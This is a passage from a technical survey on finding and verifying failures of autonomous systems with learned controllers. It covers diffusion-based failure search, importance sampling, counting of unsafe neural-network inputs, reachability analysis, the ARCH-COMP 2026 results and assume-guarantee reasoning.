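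Coverage and density measure how well generated failures match the true ones. Both use a neighbourhood around each true failure that reaches to its fifth-nearest true failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods a generated failure falls into, divided by five. It is high when generated failures lie where true ones are common, and it can exceed 1. A generator that reproduces only one of two equally common kinds of failure can still have a high density, but its coverage will be at most about one half.

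Two of the five test problems show the difference between finding many failures and finding many kinds of failure. Sensor errors make a lunar lander miss its pad in one and make an F-16's automatic recovery system fly the plane into the ground in the other. The cross-entropy method, used for comparison, repeatedly fits simple bell-shaped distributions to the worst runs and draws new runs from them.

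| System | Method | Share of runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

AST made the lander fail in nine out of ten runs, but these failures represented only 3 percent of the true ones. None of the five problems involved a learned controller. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it can be applied to a learned controller without modification, but a neural network's failure regions may be more fragmented and harder to cover.

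### Four ways to collide at an intersection

DiFS assumes a fixed starting state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed this restriction by giving the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds as input. In their tests, a simulated car enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. The disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle's position and speed over 23 time steps. The researchers trained one model for each road and compared these models with the cross-entropy method, using as the reference more than 1,000 true failures per road, which took three weeks to collect on a computer cluster.

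| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Share of generated runs that collide (diffusion / cross-entropy) | Density (diffusion / cross-entropy) | Coverage (diffusion / cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| North | 757 | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
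| East | 92.5 | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

For vehicles from the east, the diffusion model's collisions resembled the common true ones more closely than cross-entropy's did (density of 0.89 against 0.64). Cross-entropy produced too many collisions of kinds that are rare in reality. The diffusion model also had better coverage on every road where the two could be compared, but it still missed more than half of the true collisions with vehicles from the west.

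The method's speed advantage over random simulation varies greatly. For vehicles from the south, it made collisions about 150,000 times as frequent. For vehicles from the north, it made them only about six times as frequent after 90 hours of training, so random simulation might be the better choice there. The researchers set the measurement errors to a level that would produce a reasonable number of failures, so the collision rates do not describe a real sensor. The car followed a fixed policy and had no learned component.

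### Estimating a probability from a biased search

A search that deliberately causes failures can't estimate their frequency by simply counting them. Importance sampling corrects for the bias. If q(x) is the probability with which the search produces sequence x, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, N:

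P ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose engineers simulate the invented car with a power failure in half of all runs, instead of one in a million. Each resulting collision has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of them occur in 1,000 runs, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. This is correct for power failures, but the other 500 runs will almost certainly contain no collision, so the estimate leaves out joint misses and brake failures and is 12 times too low. Repeating the experiment would give nearly the same number each time, which might be mistaken for accuracy.

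*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this problem with a balancing pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half. The paper's method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. Its average error was 4 percent. In another test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk and collided in about 6 out of 100,000 runs. The method's average error in that test was 2 percent, compared with 22 percent for cross-entropy.

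Importance sampling also works on a learned component by itself. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and fitted a statistical model to predict where the network would fail. They chose new test points where this model was uncertain, near the predicted edge of a failure region, or inside a likely one. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, while 999 random approaches would produce about six misses on average. The misses formed several separate regions.

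The estimated probability of a miss was 0.58 percent for a single image, not for a whole landing. Moss and colleagues stress that this estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which real flight data could improve.

### A test on a commercial truck planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics reported the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving system. They tested the planner, the software that chooses the truck's path. It selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is not a learned controller. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors grow with distance, up to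 the limit that a sensor specification might allow.

Random simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 test runs, at a computing cost of about 2 cents per collision. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each. In four of these, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do. The researchers classed the other five as failures of the planner.

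AST's collisions were far less likely than those from DiFS, although AST is supposed to look for the most likely failure. The average log-probability was −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS, and each unit corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. AST's success also depended on its learning rate. It caused collisions in 96 percent of runs with a rate of 0.0003, but in only 3 percent with 0.001 or 0.00005. An engineer who had tried only one of the latter two rates might have concluded that the planner was much safer than it was.

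A failing run in this test is a long list of position errors, which explains little by itself. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to summarise 300 failing runs from AST. PCA finds the patterns v₁, v₂ and so on that account for most of the differences between the lists. Each list x is then approximately the average list plus a multiple of each pattern:

x ≈ μ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

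The first few multipliers replace hundreds of separate errors. A clustering algorithm sorted the failures into three modes, and reversing the calculation produced a typical error sequence for each mode. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. The largest values in the patterns fell just before the collision, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors at that point.

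The three modes may not be three different causes. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that AST is prone to mode collapse, and PCA can only sort the failures that AST finds. For errors along the road, the first three patterns explained just 40 percent of the variation. The typical sequences also began with an error to the right, although only the leftward error that followed was necessary for a collision. Engineers could remove such irrelevant parts by shrinking the sequence one time step at a time, as they would shrink a failing combination of conditions.

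The researchers also name overfitting as a problem and plan to train on a wider variety of scenarios. They tested the trained AST solver with the cut-in distance 5 metres shorter and 5 metres longer, and all the runs ended in collisions, but this is a small change. They have not yet examined whether the failures would occur on a real truck.

### Turning runs into readable rules

A list of position errors is hard to act on even after PCA. REGUARD, a tool for computer networks, produces rules that a person can read. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) applied it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. One controller, Park, assigns incoming jobs to fast and slow servers, another chooses the quality of streamed video, and the third chooses the rate at which a computer sends data.

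REGUARD searches for sequences of network conditions that maximise regret, which is how much better the best of several conventional methods performs than the learned controller under the same conditions. Regret is small when the network is so bad that every method does poorly, so the search excludes unavoidable failures, like the four truck collisions that no braking could have prevented. In the worst sequences that REGUARD found, the learned controllers lost 43 to 64 percent of the achievable performance.

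The tool then compares the learned controller with the better method step by step, marks the states in which the controller chose badly, and looks for simple thresholds that these states share. One rule for Park identifies a state as risky when four conditions hold together:

- The incoming job is small.
- Slow server 1 has noticeably more work than the least busy server.
- Fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job.
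- The load is unevenly spread across the servers.

Vague words such as "small" and "lightly" stand for exact thresholds taken from normal operation. In one difficult sequence, Park sent 97.3 percent of the small jobs to slow servers, while a simple conventional method sent 81.1 percent of them to idle fast servers.

This rule is an ordinary failure combination with four conditions. It describes the state in which Park makes its mistake but not the events that led there, which were bursts of large jobs followed by many small ones. Hè and colleagues also use the rules to correct the controllers during operation. The first set of rules closed 79 to 85 percent of the performance gap without harming performance under normal conditions, which is good evidence that the rules capture real weaknesses. However, a slow server is much less serious than a collision, and a car may not have a conventional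 controller to show what the learned one should have done.

### Sorting failures from deployment logs

Engineers can also start from failures that have already happened. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use AI models to sort recordings of failures without defining the categories beforehand. A model that processes images and text takes selected frames from around each failure and generates an explanation. A language model groups the explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list of categories. It then assigns each recording to the categories that fit.

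The researchers applied this to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, and to simulated collisions of an indoor robot controlled by a neural network. The categories for the robot's collisions included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and narrow gaps that it had misjudged. To check whether these categories were useful, the researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places with such features. Training on these samples reduced the robot's failure rate from 46 to 18 percent, while the same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 percent.

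The explanations are less reliable. On recordings of robots doing kitchen tasks, they agreed with experts' explanations in 76 percent of simulated failures and 57 percent of real ones, as judged by another language model. Gupta and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible but wrong, and that no single set of categories is the correct one. The logs they sort contain only failures. If half of the collisions happen near blank walls, blank walls may make collisions more likely, or the building may just have many of them. Recordings of successful runs would help to distinguish these possibilities, just as passed tests help testers to eliminate suspect combinations. A category such as "featureless surfaces" may also leave out a second condition that the collision depended on, such as high speed.

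### When a search finds nothing

The intersection study shows that a search can find no failures even when many exist. For vehicles from the south, the cross-entropy method ran for about 32 hours and generated no collisions, although random simulation had found 1,028. The method failed because its bell-shaped distributions could not represent such widely scattered collisions.

Random runs without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate, provided that p(x) is realistic. Runs from a guided search do not directly support such a bound, because they are not sampled at random from p(x). Corso and colleagues describe several measures of how well a set of tests covers the space of disturbances, such as the size of the largest untested gap. These measures can reveal regions that a search has missed, but they cannot show that a region is safe, and the gaps are always large for long sequences.

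Engineers can check a search by giving the simulated controller a deliberate weakness, such as ignoring the invented car's radar for one second after a sudden change in brightness. If the search misses the resulting collisions, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none. If it finds them, the engineers have some reason to expect that it would also find weaknesses of a similar kind and size. Running several methods with different settings gives further reassurance, as the truck's sensitivity to the learning rate suggests.

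All of this applies only to the disturbances included in the simulation. The truck test varied the perceived position of one vehicle, but errors in its perceived speed and heading were left for future work.

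## Exhaustive methods: unsafe input regions and reachable sets

A simulation checks one run at a time, so a failure can always lie between two runs that passed. Exhaustive methods calculate with ranges of values, so a single calculation can cover infinitely many inputs or starting states. Unlike a search, they need the network's weights and, for the closed loop, the equations that describe how the physical system moves.

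### Checking one network

The simplest task concerns a network by itself. An engineer describes a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and asks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, express this with a condition P on the input x and a condition Q on the output N(x) of the network N:

Is there an x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

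If the answer is yes, a verification program returns such an x. If the answer is no, the program has proved that the network gives no forbidden output for any input in the region. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

Suppose that the invented car's camera network had only two inputs, the glare g and the darkness d of the pedestrian's clothing, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score

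y = max(0, 0.5 − g) + max(0, 0.75 − d)

and reports a pedestrian if y is above zero. The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. The forbidden output is y = 0, and g = 1 with d = 1 produces it.

A program can cover a whole region by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If g lies between 0 and 0.4 and d can have any value, the first term lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 0.75. The score therefore lies between 0.1 and 1.25, so the network never misses the pedestrian in this region. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use this technique, which they call interval propagation, in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

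The calculated range always contains the true one but may be too wide. For example, g + (1 − g) always equals 1, but when g lies between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives a range from 0 to 2 because it treats the two appearances of g as unrelated. Limiting g to values between 0 and 0.5 gives a narrower range, from 0.5 to 1.5. So when a range is too wide to settle the question, the program can split the region and try again on each part.

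### From one unsafe input to all of them

Two networks may both fail the check, one in a tiny corner of the region and the other almost everywhere. The counting version of the problem asks what share of the inputs in the region are unsafe, and the listing version asks where they are. Marzari and colleagues describe an algorithm that answers both by asking a verification program two questions about each box, meaning a region with a fixed range for every input:

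1. Does the box contain an unsafe input? If not, record it as safe.
2. Does the box contain a safe input? If not, record it as unsafe.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and start again with each half.

For the two-input network, the algorithm needs three cuts:

| Box | Contains a miss? | Contains a detection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Yes | Yes | Cut at g = 0.5 |
| g below 0.5 | No | Not needed | Safe |
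| g from 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Cut at d = 0.5 |
| g from 0.5, d below 0.5 | No | Not needed | Safe |
| g from 0.5, d from 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Cut at d = 0.75 |
| g from 0.5, d from 0.5 to below 0.75 | No | Not needed | Safe |
| g from 0.5, d from 0.75 | Yes | No | Unsafe |

The unsafe box covers 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 percent of the inputs. It represents strong glare combined with very dark clothing, and the table proves that this is the network's only failure combination.

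The cuts happen to fall exactly on the edges of the unsafe region. If the network instead missed the pedestrian whenever g + d exceeded 1.5, boxes along the diagonal edge would contain both safe and unsafe inputs however small they became, so the program would have to stop splitting them at some minimum size. Marzari and colleagues set this minimum by treating the inputs as points on a fine grid. In their own two-input example, with a spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points are unsafe.

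Exact counting quickly becomes too slow. For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. For similar networks with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Corsi and colleagues applied a related splitting method to thousands of networks trained by reinforcement learning, including some that steer a robot. Unsafe inputs were sometimes concentrated in small regions that ordinary tests would be unlikely to reach. These regions also moved unpredictably as training continued, so engineers cannot reuse a network's old list of unsafe regions after retraining it.

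### Why counting is #P-hard

Other algorithms for counting unsafe inputs are likely to be slow too. Marzari and colleagues prove that a fast one would also give a fast way to solve #3-SAT, a famously hard counting problem from logic.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with up to three yes-or-no variables, such as "a or b or not c". A solution must make every clause true. To turn the formula into a network, let each variable be an input with the value 0 or 1, and replace "not c" by 1 − c. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

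1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the results for all n clauses, so it equals n exactly when the inputs solve the formula. If n is the forbidden output, each solution corresponds to one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions.

Counting these solutions is at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Counting unsafe inputs is therefore #P-hard. Listing the unsafe regions is at least as hard, because anyone with the list could add up the regions' sizes to get the count. The proof concerns the worst case, and some networks may be much easier. But a network with many inputs can have so many separate unsafe regions that even writing them down would take too long.

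### Faster lists with a probabilistic guarantee

Accepting a small risk of error avoids much of this work. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which tests 3,500 random inputs from each box instead of answering the two questions about it. If all the inputs are safe, it records the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, unless the box has reached a minimum size.

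If more than 0.5 percent of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the unsafe part is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of labeling any such box "safe" is below 0.1 percent. An engineer can therefore be 99.9 percent confident that at most 0.5 percent of each "safe" box is unsafe.

For one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe produced 335 safe boxes in 0.4 seconds. The boxes covered 78.5 percent of the inputs. An exact count gave 79.1 percent but took nearly four hours. On a network from ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ε-ProVe produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds.

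The remaining 0.5 percent matters because it can contain an entire failure combination. A failure that occurs only when three inputs are each in the top sixth of their range takes up (1/6)³ = 0.46 percent of the space, so it could go unnoticed inside a "safe" box. The percentage also measures volume, not how often the system meets those inputs. A narrow range of sun angles may be a tiny part of the input space and still last for half an evening drive.

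A second method, CountingProVe, estimates the share of unsafe inputs without listing them. It splits the region so that half of a sample of unsafe inputs falls on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until an exact count is feasible. After s splits, each unsafe input has a 2⁻ˢ chance of remaining, so multiplying the number that remain by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. The method runs this procedure 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly, and keeps the smallest, which is a lower bound with at least 99 percent confidence. Applying the same procedure to safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe share.

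Marzari and colleagues used CountingProVe to check an ACAS Xu rule about "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is needed. Under the rule, this advice must never have the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In one network, between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of the inputs broke the rule. CountingProVe took four hours to find this range, whereas a conventional verification program found a single violation in about eight seconds.

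Later work also uses approximate lists, but for different purposes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) looks for compact lists, which are easier to interpret, and gives probabilistic guarantees for how pure the regions are and how much they cover. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate lists only to guide the training of a network that certifies safety, and relies on formal verification for the final guarantee. This seems sensible, because an error in the list can waste training time but cannot produce a false proof.

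### Forward reachability

An unsafe output does not always cause an accident in the closed loop, so forward reachability analysis covers the physical system as well as the network. It starts from a set of states and calculates every command the network could give in those states, then every state the system could reach by the next cycle. It repeats this for every cycle in a chosen period. If the reachable set contains no erroneous state, no run from the starting set can fail within that period.

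Programs can rarely calculate the reachable set exactly, so they enclose it in a simpler shape, called an over-approximation. This shape contains every state the system can reach, and usually some that it can't. If the shape contains no erroneous states, the system can't reach any. If it does contain some, the failure may be real, or the system may never reach those states.

Suppose the invented car has been braking on a wet road for up to one second. Its possible states range from 14 m/s at 30 metres from the pedestrian to 10 m/s at 18 metres, and from any of them it stops 5.5 metres short. The smallest box around these states also contains 14 m/s at 18 metres, which the car cannot reach. A car in that state would hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

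Splitting the starting set into four boxes, each covering 1 m/s of speed, removes the false alarm. The worst state in any box is now 14 m/s at 26.6 metres, from which the car still stops 2.1 metres short, so the program has proved that the car is safe.

Over-approximation errors accumulate because each cycle starts from the previous enclosure, including its impossible states, and puts a new enclosure around the result. A program can limit this by using more flexible shapes than boxes or by considering several cycles together. Both take more computing time per step. Splitting also takes far more computing time as the number of state variables grows. For example, cutting each of six variables into five parts gives 15,625 boxes.

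### Backward reachability

Forward analysis shows whether a particular starting set is safe. Backward analysis starts from the accident and calculates which states lead to it. This comes closer to a full list of failures because engineers don't have to choose a starting set first.

For the invented car, this calculation is simple. Suppose both sensors miss the pedestrian in the first n cycles, after which the car brakes at a. From speed v, it then fails at every starting gap up to

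0.1 × n × v + v²/2a

With eight joint misses at 14 m/s on a wet road, this distance is 35.7 metres, just over the sensors' 35-metre range. The same formula covers every other speed, gap and number of misses.

A neural network makes the backward step harder because it cannot simply run in reverse. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, for instance, so a zero output could have come from infinitely many inputs. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this problem in three steps:

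1. Ignore the network and find all states from which some permitted command would lead to the accident in one cycle.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands that the network gives in those states.
3. Keep only the states from which a command within these bounds leads to the accident.

Repeating the procedure gives the states that lead to an accident in two cycles, three cycles and so on.

The result is again approximate. A list of dangerous starting states is safe to rely on only if it is an over-approximation, which contains every dangerous state and perhaps some harmless ones. If engineers know only that the invented car brakes at between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, they should use 3.5 in the calculation. Without any misses, the list at 14 m/s then includes all gaps up to 28 metres, although the true limit may be 24.5 metres. Using 4.5 would give a limit of 21.8 metres and could leave out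 real collisions. A list of *safe* starting states must instead leave out any state that is in doubt.

Rober and colleagues used a simulated robot heading for an obstacle to show the advantage of backward analysis. The robot passed above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. The forward analysis enclosed both groups of paths in one shape, which also covered the obstacle, so it could not prove that the robot was safe. The backward analysis proved in 2 seconds that the robot was safe.

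In a variant with a more realistic steering model, the list also revealed a weakness that a verdict of "safe" would have hidden. The network represented the robot's heading as a number between 0 and 2π, where both endpoints mean "right". It gave a heading near 0 just above the centre line and near 2π just below it. Because the network's output is continuous, it had to pass through π in between, which sent the robot left. This was harmless on the left of the obstacle, where the robot started, but a robot on the right would have driven into the obstacle. Representing the heading as a number between −π and π would have moved the weakness to the left side and made the system unsafe.

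Errors also accumulate in backward calculations. In a test with two state variables, handling each step separately produced a final set about 25 times too large. Keeping the constraints from all the steps together reduced this to between five and six times. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, concentrating the splits where the error was largest and speeding up the calculations cut the time for a proof from 3,796 seconds to 28.

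### The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition is a good guide to what forward reachability tools can do. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The networks had at most five hidden layers, 12 inputs, 6 outputs and about a thousand neurons.

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. For five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which totals about 52 metres at 30 m/s. The network receives the exact distance and speeds.

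VerticalCAS is a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system in which nine small networks advise a pilot once a second on whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and descends at one of four speeds. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to most advice with several different accelerations. The tools analyzed a simplified version in which the pilot either always picks the middle one or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

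In the table, "proved" means the tool proved the requirement for the whole starting set, and "violated" means it found a real violation. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| VerticalCAS | 3 cases proved, 5 violated, under 0.3 s each | 3 cases proved, 5 violated, under 0.4 s each | – | 2 cases proved, 2 violated, under 0.1 s each |
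| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | All proved, 2 to 9 s | All proved, 3 to 7 s | Two proved, 0.04 s each | All proved, 0.1 to 66 s |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | – | Proved, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Violated, 0.03 s | Proved, 4 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 1 s | – | Violated, 0.4 s |
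| Aeroplane | Violated, 7 s | Violated, 6 s | – | Violated, 2 s |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Unclear, 0.9 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Undecided | – | – |
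| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |

At least one tool reached a definite answer on 10 of the 12 benchmarks, all except the balanced pole and the docking spacecraft. Simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew enormously, and JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds. For the pole, CORA shrank the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of the volume. The definite answers were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several benchmarks.

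Two of the VerticalCAS failures are poor evidence about the networks, because no advice could have met the requirement for the whole starting set. An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the other and descends at 28.5 feet per second would be only 97.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows. At 25.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts at 129 feet would also come too close. At 22.5 feet per second, advice could still have met the requirement for the whole set. The violation there occurred only with the pilot's less favourable choices, so it came from the combination of advice and response. The proofs also do not cover pilots who mix the two strategies.

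In the navigation benchmark, CORA needed 412 seconds for a network with standard training and 2 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers who expect to need a proof should therefore consider training the controller on sets.

The result for the single pendulum depends on how often the controller updates its command. With 20 updates a second, three tools proved that the pendulum meets the requirement. The tool immrax can analyse only controllers that update continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum failed to reach the required range in time. The immrax result for attitude control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues record it as a violation in one place and a proof in another.

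### Finding and repairing failing regions

Proofs often fail, and engineers then need to know which commands to change. The command just before a collision may not be the one to change, because the car may have been going too fast for several cycles. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, which combines forward analysis with a backward search for the last moment when a different command would have helped.

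The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and give one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues use a kind of learned controller that converts exactly into a digital circuit, so they can change the command in one cell without affecting the others. ReachECO works as follows:

1. Calculate the reachable set forwards until a command leads from some box to an unsafe state.
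2. Look for a different command that keeps every state in that box safe.
3. If there is none, go back one cycle and look for a command that allows the system to stay safe for one cycle longer. Continue backwards as far as necessary.
4. Record any region from which no permitted commands can prevent a failure. These regions form the losing set.
5. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together, and stay close to the original controller.
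6. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest cycle that the changes affect.

ReachECO returns either a controller it has proved safe or "unknown". The proof can cover unlimited time if the analysis reaches a cycle that adds no new states.

The losing set contains only regions that ReachECO has certified as beyond rescue, so it may be incomplete. A list of dangerous starting states would instead need to be complete, even if it included some safe states. Missing regions do not weaken ReachECO's proof, because the forward analysis still checks for collisions. But wrongly including a state that the controller could rescue might make ReachECO reject a good repair.

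Kresse and colleagues first tested the method on five controllers for a car approaching a slower one. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when it was given only that a collision was unsafe, and 2 seconds when it was also given the exact losing set. With a smaller starting set, recording losing regions during the search cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In contrast, further training of conventional networks with a safety objective produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

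The second test was spacecraft docking, with a larger starting set than in ARCH-COMP. ReachECO proved three controllers safe until they docked, in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of the simulated runs from the starting set, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total. This does not solve the ARCH-COMP benchmark, because the researchers trained their own controllers and used a type that is easier to analyse.

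In the third test, a simulated car had to steer between obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but the forward analysis found a possible collision after three cycles. ReachECO produced a provably safe version in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the random runs almost never entered. The analysis may have found rare failures that the simulations missed, or its over-approximation may have caused a false alarm. Simulating many runs from inside the changed cells could help distinguish the two, but would not show whether the car can reach those cells from its normal starting states.

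### What limits exhaustive methods

The number of state variables is the most obvious limit. The quadrotor has 12, and CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour to analyse it. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, with a trillionth of the original volume. CORA took 33 seconds, so the shape a tool uses to enclose the states can matter as much as the number of variables. Still, 12 is few for road traffic, where every nearby vehicle adds at least a position and a speed. Kresse and colleagues, who tested low-dimensional systems, consider systems with more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

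These methods also require an accurate model of the physical system. A proof that the invented car stops on a dry road, with braking at 7 m/s², does not apply to a wet one. Engineers can replace the exact value with a range, such as 4 to 7 m/s², and the proof covers every value in that range. But a wider range makes the reachable set larger, so the proof may fail. Like a simulation, a proof does not account for anything the model leaves out, such as a delay in the brakes. In the pendulum example, even the timing of the controller's updates can change the result.

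Camera input is harder still. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, while the largest ARCH-COMP network has 12 inputs. A more fundamental problem is that forward analysis requires the set of images the camera could produce in each state, and no equation derives that set from a description such as "a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in low sun". Most of these proofs therefore concern controllers that receive exact positions and speeds.

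## Unspecified components: deriving what the learned part must not do

When a controller relies on a camera, engineers can leave the camera and the network that interprets its images out of the analysis. They model only the parts they understand, such as the controller's rules, the brakes and the vehicle's motion, and ask which outputs from the network would cause harm.

### A stand-in that can output anything

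The simplest stand-in for a network can give any possible output in any cycle, so it can do whatever a real network does. If no sequence of outputs violates the safety property, the system is safe with any network, in any weather and after any retraining.

The invented car passes this test as long as its radar works, because the radar detects the pedestrian at 35 metres and no output from the network can release the brakes. If the radar is dead, the car fails, because the stand-in may never report the pedestrian. Even when the radar works, the stand-in can report a pedestrian on an empty road and cause the car's other hazard, braking too sharply for the traffic behind.

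The stand-in for the network can miss a pedestrian in every image, even in full daylight and from five metres away, though a real network may never make such mistakes. The method never overlooks a harmful output, but it will classify most systems as unsafe, because designers rarely add a network whose outputs don't matter. The failing runs are more useful than the verdict because they show which outputs the network has to avoid.

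### The weakest assumption

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from software verification, turns those failing runs into a requirement. Let M be the known part of the system, N the learned component and P the safety property. Engineers first prove that M satisfies P whenever the component connected to it satisfies some assumption A. If they then show that N satisfies A, the whole system satisfies P. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems with neural networks and identified choosing a suitable A as the main difficulty.

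"The network is always right" would be a sufficient assumption, but no real network satisfies it. The weakest assumption rules out only what it must. For every possible component N:

N satisfies A exactly when M with N satisfies P.

For the invented car with a dead radar, the weakest assumption is that the network reports the pedestrian in at least one of the first 15 images on a dry road, or at least one of the first eight on a wet road. The other images don't matter for this safety property.

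If engineers leave the radar unspecified too, the dry-road assumption becomes "the network or the radar reports something in at least one of the first 15 cycles". They can't split this into separate requirements for the network and the radar without asking for more than necessary. For example, requiring the network to detect the pedestrian in time would rule out a car whose network sometimes fails to do this but whose radar always detects the pedestrian in time.

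### Building the assumption step by step

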